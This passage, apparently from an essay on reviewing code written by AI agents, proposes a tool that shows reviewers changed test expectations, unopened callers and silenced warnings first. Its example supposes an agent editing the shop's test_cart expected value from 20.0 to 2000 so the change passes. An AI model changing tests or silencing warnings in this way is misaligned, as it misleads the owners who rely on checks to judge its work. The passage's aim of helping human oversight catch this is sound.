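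Human review is the closest thing to a final standard, but it is inconsistent: METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Agents can also write code faster than people can read it. A dependency tool could help reviewers by showing them the most informative parts of a change first: existing tests whose expected values changed, callers in the impact set that the agent never opened, and warnings that the agent silenced. For the shop, the first item would be `test_cart`, with 20.0 replaced by 2000, and the owners could reject the change without reading the rest of the code.
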